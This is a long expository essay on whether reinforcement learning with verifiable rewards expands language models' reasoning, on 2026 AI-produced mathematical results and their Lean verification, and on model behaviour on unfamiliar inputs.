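Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, so it can in principle reward a solution that nobody has written down. It also supplies the evaluation that Sutton says generative models lack. But a model has to produce a solution before RLVR can reward it, and researchers disagree about how far this training can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with.

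### Why a problem with no correct attempt teaches nothing

In each round of RLVR, the model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several attempts by random sampling. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct attempts more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

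In GRPO, a widely used version, the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. If the model succeeds with probability 0.01, about 8% of its groups of eight contain a correct attempt.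 At a probability of 0.0001, fewer than one group in 1,000 does.

This doesn't prove that the model will never solve such a problem. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on easier ones may raise its chance of solving harder ones.

### How averages hide gains and losses

Researchers usually compare pass@k before and after training. Drawing just k attempts at each problem gives a noisy estimate, so the standard method draws a larger number n, counts the correct attempts c, and computes

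pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With four attempts, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs miss the correct attempt, so pass@2 is 0.5. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

That average can rise at small k and fall at large k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.01, and the trained model with probabilities 0.95 and 0.

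| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.255 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.488 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.500 |
| 256 | 0.962 | 0.500 |

The trained model scores almost twice as high with one attempt (k = 1), but the base model overtakes it at k = 5. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, which the trained model can no longer solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes crossing curves to training that pushes some success probabilities towards 1 and others towards 0.

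### The evidence that training narrows a model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models overtook their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning as the number of attempts per problem, k, increased. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with their trained versions, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

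The models also solved mostly the same problems before and after training. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 math competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also followed one 7-billion model during training on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

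| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, other problems | Pass@256, other problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The gain at one attempt is much larger than the loss at 256. The loss depends somewhat on the algorithm. In a comparison of six versions of RLVR, Reinforce++ scored above the starting model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets, though by less than a percentage point.

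Yue and colleagues conclude from these results that the base model's abilities limit those of the trained model. They also report that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's responses, but they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, which uses solutions written by a stronger model, scored higher than its base model at every k they tested.

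### Lucky answers and unaffordable budgets

Some of a base model's successes after many attempts might be due to luck. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) explains that the reward in RLVR depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning before it, and pass@k is usually scored the same way. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would have a 63% chance of including the right one.

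Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six, leaving out one ambiguous case. These samples are small, and soundness is partly a matter of judgement. One response they print as an example of correct reasoning gives the sum of four numbers as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the answer is right, and a generous marker might accept the response because its method is also right.

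Programming is better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. The curves crossed there as well. In mathematics, the choice of measure may matter more. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Wen and colleagues that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, RLVR looks better at encouraging correct reasoning.

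Another objection is that chatbot users won't pay for 1,024 answers or know which one to keep. For them, the relevant result is the rise from 10% to 28% at one attempt. Yue and colleagues accept this, since they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's abilities rather than to measure its usefulness. Sampling many answers makes sense when a computer can check each one with little computation, as with formal proofs and code, and losing a rare solution is then a real disadvantage.

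### Longer training

Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table above was 450 steps, so training may have stopped before the model learned anything new. Liu and colleagues, who developed a prolonged training method called ProRL, argue that a model trained for longer can find strategies that the starting model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling, especially on tasks where the starting model performs poorly.

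Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested two released ProRL models with 1.5 billion parameters. They compared each with its starting model, which had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, and drew between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem. Instead of comparing averages, they counted which problems each model solved at least once. For the second version, the counts were:

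| Solved by | Problems |
| --- | --- |
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Random variation moves some problems between categories, but if the two models were equally likely to solve each problem, the gains and losses would be about equal. Here the losses are more than three times the gains. Wu and colleagues also found more losses than gains in every other model they tested, though the difference was small at 14 billion parameters.

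On three kinds of puzzle, including a graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model outperformed its starting model even at the largest number of attempts shown. Some of this advantage could come from answer formatting, because ProRL had trained on this family of puzzles and the starting model often gave answers in a form that the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and converted many of these answers before scoring them, which should have removed much of the problem. On another set of graph-colouring problems, the trained model succeeded on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

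Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the two sides with a theory in which training first narrows a model and may later widen it. They analyse a single choice of token. If p(v) is the probability of token v and A(v) is its advantage, the expected change in its score before the softmax step is proportional to

p(v) × [(1 − p(v)) × A(v) − Σ p(u) × A(u)]

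where the sum runs over all the other tokens u. The factor p(v) at the front means that a token with a probability of 0.001 hardly moves, even if it leads to the best solution. Early training therefore strengthens good options that the model already uses. Once such an option has a probability near 1, the factor 1 − p(v) is close to zero and its growth slows. If the model then happens to sample the better token, training can shift probability towards it.

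This explains how prolonged training could help, but it doesn't show that it will. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps and saw the opposite order on two benchmarks, where the model solved a few more problems partway through, then finished below its starting point. That run may have been too short to reach Yao and colleagues' second stage. As a remedy, they propose training mainly by lowering the probability of failed attempts, which they report improves performance while largely preserving the variety of the model's answers.

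The results also depend on the task and the size of the model. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the curves on AIME crossed at k = 64 for a 7-billion-parameter model but never crossed for a 32-billion-parameter one. On artificial logic puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining data than school mathematics, both trained models solved problems that their base models did not. The paper also found that raising the sampling temperature recovered some of the trained models' losses at large k, so part of the apparent narrowing comes from the sampling rule.

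### Combining steps the model already knows

Wang and colleagues explain how RLVR could make an unsolved problem solvable without teaching any new step. If a problem needs five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training on single steps raises the success rate on each to 70%, the model solves it about 17% of the time.

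The researchers tested this using four invented systems of algebra that the models were unlikely to have seen. In one, an element is three letters, and combining two elements means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. So A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of at most 12 billion parameters on single operations, then tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five operations.

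The study looked at problems on which a starting model had failed all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these in at least one of eight attempts, and their average success rate on the problems they solved was about 60%. The product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted success on the whole problem, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

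Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but in their own example, whether it counts as new depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. A model that succeeds with probability 0.0024 has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. With the largest number of attempts Yue and colleagues allow, that problem would probably count as already solvable.

The argument about budgets is weaker for longer chains. If a solution needs 200 steps and a model gets each right with probability 0.9, it succeeds about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 0.99 per step, it succeeds 13% of the time. The original model could already produce every step, but no practical amount of sampling from it would have found the whole solution. This calculation simplifies real proofs, where steps are not independent and a model can notice and repair mistakes. Even so, the claim that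 RLVR only makes existing skills more reliable is compatible with large gains on long problems and with solutions that are new as a whole.

### Adding a little help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues address the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. They make 256 attempts per problem to find the problems a model solves rarely or never. A stronger model then writes solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, and they train the smaller model on these solutions before another round of RLVR. They repeated this cycle three times with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

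Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models on three mathematics benchmarks, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had not solved a problem in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, because the trained models failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved.

This is good evidence that the boundary can move, but not that reinforcement learning alone moved it. The teacher's solutions are a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues agreed can extend a model's abilities. The main comparison doesn't include a model that received those solutions but not the later reinforcement learning. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of the MATH500 benchmark at the first attempt, compared with 34.5% in Yue and colleagues'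 tests, so some of the improvement may come from better elicitation.

### Why games gave clearer results

People who expect RLVR to discover new methods often point to Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised professional commentators. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose that move about one time in 10,000. It had first learned to imitate human games, then improved by playing against itself. During a match, it searched through possible continuations and estimated who would win from each. The search could therefore favour a move that imitation alone made very unlikely. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games and learned from the rules, search and the results of games against itself.

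Self-play avoids the worst difficulty of RLVR, which is that a language model may fail every attempt at a problem far beyond its ability, so it has nothing to learn from. When a program plays an equally strong opponent, one side usually wins, which gives it something to learn from at every level of skill. Yue and colleagues add that a language model chooses among vastly more possible sequences than a Go program does. The model needs pretraining to find any rewarded answer, but pretraining also keeps most of its attempts close to familiar ones. They suggest better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as remedies.

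AlphaGo's Move 37 doesn't show that sampling whole answers and scoring them at the end will work as well as search. Go also has an exact rule for deciding the winner, and most scientific questions have no such rule.

### Telling a new ability from a raised probability

Under plain random sampling, a base model gives every text some probability, so every solution is trivially "already in" it. A useful test therefore has to state how many attempts the model gets. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, its true probability of success is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That upper bound is about 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.04% after 8,192. The test also needs fresh problems, a check of the reasoning, and a serious effort to get the base model to answer in the right form.

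Comparing individual steps would be more informative than using a larger sampling budget. Researchers could give the starting model the trained model's solution up to the decisive step and see whether the starting model continues correctly. If it often does, training made steps it could already take more reliable. If it almost never does, even with different prompts and many attempts, the trained model has probably learned a step that the starting model lacked. Wang and colleagues come closest to this test by measuring steps separately, but they use artificial algebra and small models. The largest model in any of these pass@k comparisons has 32 billion parameters, so the results show what particular training runs did but don't establish a limit on RLVR that holds at every scale.

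## What AI-produced mathematics shows about novelty

Mathematics is an unusually clear test of whether a model can produce something its training data did not contain. An open problem has no published solution to copy, and mathematicians can check a proposed proof step by step. Most fields lack at least one of these advantages. Testing a new theory in biology, for example, may take years of experiments.

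The first advantage depends on the problem really being open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the solutions GPT-5 found were already in the literature.

A correct solution to an open problem may contain nothing new except the theorem, because routine use of known techniques sometimes settles a question that nobody had bothered to attack. In February 2026, the Fields medalist Martin Hairer doubted that any language model had come up with a genuinely new idea or concept, which is a higher bar than solving an open problem.

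### What a Lean check establishes

Several of the 2026 results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved in the file, so readers don't have to trust the proof's author.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists what the kernel leaves to people. An author can add an axiom, which amounts to assuming something instead of proving it. An author can also mark a gap with the word "sorry", and everything built on the gap then goes through. Some commands hand part of the checking to Lean's compiler, which enlarges the amount of code that readers have to trust. Standard commands reveal extra axioms, so these problems are fairly easy to catch.

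It is harder to check whether the formal statement means what its title claims. In June 2026, somebody advertised a Lean proof that P = NP, the widely doubted claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. According to the website PostQuantum, the first version of the project defined its main proposition as "True". Lean's kernel will accept a proof of that, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice that it has nothing to do with P and NP.

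A Lean check also has no bearing on whether a proof is original, whether it credits the right people or whether anybody understands it.

### The unit-distance conjecture

Suppose we place n points in the plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Points in a row with unit spacing give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946, Erdős showed that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

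On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the conjectured limit by a polynomial factor, so the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for some fixed positive δ. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. A formal Lean proof is also available in *Erdos90*, from the GitHub user plby.

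OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. Nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics, built software around it to search through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem. The problem was one of a collection of Erdős problems given to the model, so how impressive the success is depends partly on how many of the others it failed to solve.

A publicly released model reportedly reproduced the disproof later, which would mean the ability was not limited to one internal system. But the disproof was public by then, so reproducing it is evidence of discovery only if the model had not seen it in training and could not look it up.

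Mathematicians who studied the disproof were impressed by the result but less so by the method. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* says the approach was straightforward in hindsight and used existing tools, but no human had tried it. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture. She said the experts who gathered to interpret the model's answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. The mathematician Daniel Litt guessed that the model "got lucky" in finding one of the cases where experts had tried and missed something.

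These comments support the view that the model recombined known material, but they fit less well with the idea that a model can only follow the prevailing opinion in its training data. If most experts believed the conjecture, most of their writing about it presumably favored it, yet the model disproved it. Little is also lost when a model tries an unpopular direction and fails, whereas a mathematician may spend a year looking for a counterexample to a true statement and end up with no result.

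### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, which OpenAI had expanded because the model had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*.

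| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Problems posed to the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems with published results | 372 |
| Claimed full solutions | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
| Claimed solutions of special cases | 27%, or about 100 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42%, or about 156 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn by 10 October | 3 of 722 |
| Manuscripts repaired or corrected by then | 14 of 722 |

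Published results cover about 9% of the problems, and claimed full solutions about 6%. Neither figure is quite a success rate. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved lesser problems that don't appear. Some of the claimed solutions may also be wrong, and Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

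OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that an error had spread between manuscripts. He told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified results first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but he worried about the majority that lacked Lean verification and thought some of them would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

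One result that does have a Lean proof concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these real parts equal 1/2. The model proved that none exceeds 7/8, and the symmetry of the zeros then rules out real parts below 1/8. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only thin regions near 0 and 1, which become narrower as the imaginary part grows.

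The result limits how far the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate. Ignoring smaller factors, the difference is at most about x^(7/8), whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give x^(1/2). For x = 10^40, the two bounds are 10^35 and 10^20, so the new one is much weaker. But the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote on 8 October that no one had imagined proving so strong a partial result without proving the hypothesis itself.

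Leech and colleagues report that the proof contains a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers such as primes by removing unwanted ones. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, so the method is new but built largely from known parts. The proof is also not typical of the release, since OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure, and people edited the write-up for readability.

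Another manuscript concerns whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for solutions in whole numbers. The natural way to extend that result to fractions is to find a formula of a certain simple kind that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's proof does not need such a formula, which would be an original way around the obstacle if the proof holds. But the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote.

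Most of the 372 results in the release are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples. Wood explained the unit-distance result by saying that belief in the conjecture had kept people from finding a counterexample, but this cannot account for most of the release.

Some of the questions may be new too. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspected the model had posed certain questions itself. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, which were very specialised or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point. Choosing a good question is often the more creative part of research, so it would be useful to know whether the model chose these.

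Opinions of the collection varied. Michael Douglas of Harvard said its publication began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his part of number theory and found seven relevant. These judgements are compatible, since a collection of 722 manuscripts can contain a few major theorems and many badly written or unimportant papers.

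### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He said their method also proved the generalised version, which covers a wider family of functions. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

#### The older method

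*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the note, in which Alpöge says the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov. In 1969, Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the task is to bound the number of solutions of an equation in a finite number system.

In simplified form, Stepanov's idea is to construct a polynomial, not zero everywhere, that vanishes at every solution, and to make it vanish to high order. (The polynomial (x − 2)³, for example, vanishes to order 3 at x = 2.) A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros if we count a zero of order m as m zeros. If there are N solutions and the polynomial vanishes to order m at each, then

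N × m ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m

With D = 1,000 and m = 10, there can be at most 100 solutions. A higher order gives a tighter bound. A polynomial vanishes to order m when it and its first m − 1 derivatives all vanish (small finite systems need a modified kind of derivative). The method fails for ordinary primes because this step would require something like differentiating whole numbers.

#### What Alpöge and Claude added

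Alpöge and Claude replaced the high-order zeros with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift plays a role similar to one extra order of vanishing. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts to study a weighted count of the primes up to X, so X = 1,000,000 would need 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians, though he added that in hindsight the length could hardly have been anything else.

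| Part of the argument | Origin, in Alpöge's account |
| --- | --- |
| Bounding a count by using zeros of high order | Stepanov's 1969 proof |
| Combining two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and choosing where to try them | Alpöge |
| Using chained theta lifts in place of high-order zeros | Alpöge and Claude, following ideas from the simplified setting |
| The length of the chain, and tens of comparable suggestions | Claude |

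The boundaries are less clear than they look in a table. The note says the simplified setting "led us" to chained theta lifts, while Hindustan Times credits the substitution to Alpöge. His timeline also begins with a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so some of the inspiration may have come from another company's model. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his description of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

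#### How others checked it

The correctness of the proof doesn't depend on that description. On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which supports the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. In a joint statement quoted in Mint (2026), the two organizations report using several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The organizations worked from an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the checks.

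The usual worry about the formal statement is also weaker here. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in the Mathlib library more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that they proved Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes. Another hit a computation limit on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

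Early news reports that called the proof unverified are therefore out of date. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Understanding the proof will take longer than checking it. A machine-written draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge considered it unreadable. In a press report reposted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, in the same report, compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. That comparison seems to fit the evidence, since an expert and a model found the proof together and we can't tell from it whether either could have found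 it alone.

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may have found another route without AI. His draft of more than 900 pages, announced the same day, takes a completely different approach. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, although Masullo said it was not fit for submission.

### Failures, cost, help and earlier work

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, has given four reasons not to take such announcements at face value: companies may not report failures, the computation may have been very expensive, people may have given important help, and the answer may draw on existing literature.

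OpenAI disclosed more about failures in its October release than in earlier ones. When it announced ten results by an early version of its model Astra in August 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not revealed how many other problems it had tried the model on. In October, the company gave the total, but Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems as well, because a list of failures would show which kinds of mathematics the model cannot yet do.

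Counting failed attempts also raises the cost per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. The model worked on almost 11 problems for every one with a published result, so if the unsuccessful attempts took as long as the successful ones, each published result took about 32 hours, which is still inexpensive for a theorem. This estimate doesn't apply to the largest results, such as the one on the zeta function.

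The amount of human help varies greatly. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. However, Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of them. Some papers now state who did what. An August 2026 paper on the zeta function (Claude, 2026) lists the model as its author and attributes the argument to it, but credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis is at the opposite extreme from the single-prompt results, with about six weeks of direction by a specialist.

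The objection about earlier work has caused the most trouble in practice. OpenAI said that there had been no progress on the main results of the problems in its August release for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts then found that two of the most exciting proofs used ideas from the recent literature without proper citation. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University questioned whether the company had drawn on unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denied this and later credited both men with concurrent work on a related problem, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. A Lean proof cannot settle such a dispute, because it establishes that the result is valid but not where the ideas came from.

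Controlled tests avoid some of these difficulties because testers fix the problems in advance and see every failure. In First Proof, a group of research mathematicians gives AI systems problems from their own research. The first ten problems appeared in February 2026, and a second batch followed in June. The problems were lemmas, smaller theorems used to prove a larger result, of a size one might give a talented graduate student. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, a team member, told Scientific American that they wanted problems that required some originality and could not be solved by just combining standard techniques.

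The people who posed First Proof's problems already knew the solutions, so the project tests whether a model can find a proof, but not whether it can solve a problem that no mathematician has solved. Scoring is also slow, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents an internal model's attempts at the first ten problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

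FrontierMath Erdős uses 68 open Erdős problems and allows a model $300 for each. The best score is two problems solved, or 3%. At the 9% rate of the October release, a model would be expected to solve about six. The $300 budget is within the range that Leech and colleagues estimate for an average October result, so the budget alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The models and problems also differ, and two successes are too few for a precise comparison. Still, a model that solves famous problems may fail at nearly all the open problems on a list that someone else chose.

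### Recombination, method or concept

The unit-distance disproof is the easiest to classify. It proved a new theorem by applying existing tools to a problem where they had not been used before, which makes it a combinational result in Boden's terms. The proof about the zeros of the zeta function goes further because it includes a new sieve and a way to make two methods work together.

The Riemann proof is harder to classify. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March 2026 interview in which Tao said that people prize problems like this one partly because a solution probably needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Alpöge's account fits the second possibility. In it, he and Claude adapted a known pattern of argument to a setting where its central tool did not exist and found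 a replacement in another part of number theory. This counts as a new method if his account is accurate. Nobody can tell whether the proof also contains a new concept until people have read much more of it.

Critics can fairly call all of this recombination, but so is a great deal of human mathematics. Stepanov adapted his polynomials from a technique that Axel Thue had used in 1909 to study how closely fractions can approximate other numbers. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s by establishing part of a link between two kinds of mathematical object. Other mathematicians had conjectured the link decades earlier, and Ken Ribet had shown that it would imply the theorem. Wiles needed new techniques, and nobody thinks less of his proof because it built on earlier work. The criticism has more force when the combination was easy and nobody had tried it, which is how Scientific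 American described the unit-distance result.

Hairer's doubt concerned new concepts, which are rarer. Around 1960, Alexander Grothendieck introduced schemes, a new kind of geometric object, and mathematicians have since used them to state and prove theorems they could not have expressed before. None of the 2026 results has yet had that effect, but a few weeks or months is too short a time to judge, and very few human mathematicians have produced such a concept either. Alpöge expects other people to simplify the Riemann proof enormously, perhaps very soon. If a short version rests on an idea that mathematicians then use elsewhere, the case for a new concept will be much stronger.

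## How models behave on inputs unlike their training data

The mathematical results of 2026 answered open questions, but mathematicians pose such questions in a style common in journals and textbooks, so a model that receives one has already trained on many similar-looking problems. An input can be new in one respect and familiar in every other, so calling it out-of-distribution means little unless we specify how it differs from the training data.

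Suppose a model has learned arithmetic only from sums of two three-digit numbers, written like "412 + 305 =", and from separate examples of multiplying by 3.

| What changes | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Task | 412 − 305 = |
| Length | 41,278 + 30,566 = |
| Format | What do you get if you add 305 to 412? |
| Combination of skills | (412 + 305) × 3 = |

The model might cope with the new format and fail on the longer numbers, or the reverse.

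Outsiders can rarely establish that an input is unlike a commercial model's training data in any respect, because companies keep the data secret. A question that appears nowhere on the public web may still resemble licensed text, machine-written examples or practice tasks a developer made for reinforcement learning. Researchers can avoid this problem by training their own models on data they control, but these are usually much smaller than commercial models.

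### One recipe, many models

Developers usually test a trained model on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, and so can't be distinguished by this test, but behave differently elsewhere.

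One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

The rate is 0.3 both with β = 0.5 and D = 5 and with β = 0.4 and D = 10, so early case counts don't show which version is right. But infections peak at about 23% of the population in the first version and about 40% in the second.

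Neural networks have far more parameters than this, so they can fit the same data in more ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of one image classifier, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the parameters' starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted ones.

The architecture, objective and data therefore don't fully determine what a model does with unfamiliar inputs. Including the random seed in the specification restores determinism, but nobody knows how to predict a model's behaviour from its seed. This makes it harder to infer a model's limits from its training recipe, because the same recipe can produce different models. A benchmark built from the same kind of data as the training set can't show which of these models a developer has.

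### Step-by-step reasoning on unfamiliar tasks

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the practice of writing out intermediate steps before an answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) proposes that models produce these steps by approximating reasoning they saw in training, so their success depends on how far a question departs from the training data in task, length or format. The paper studies this by training models on data the researchers control.

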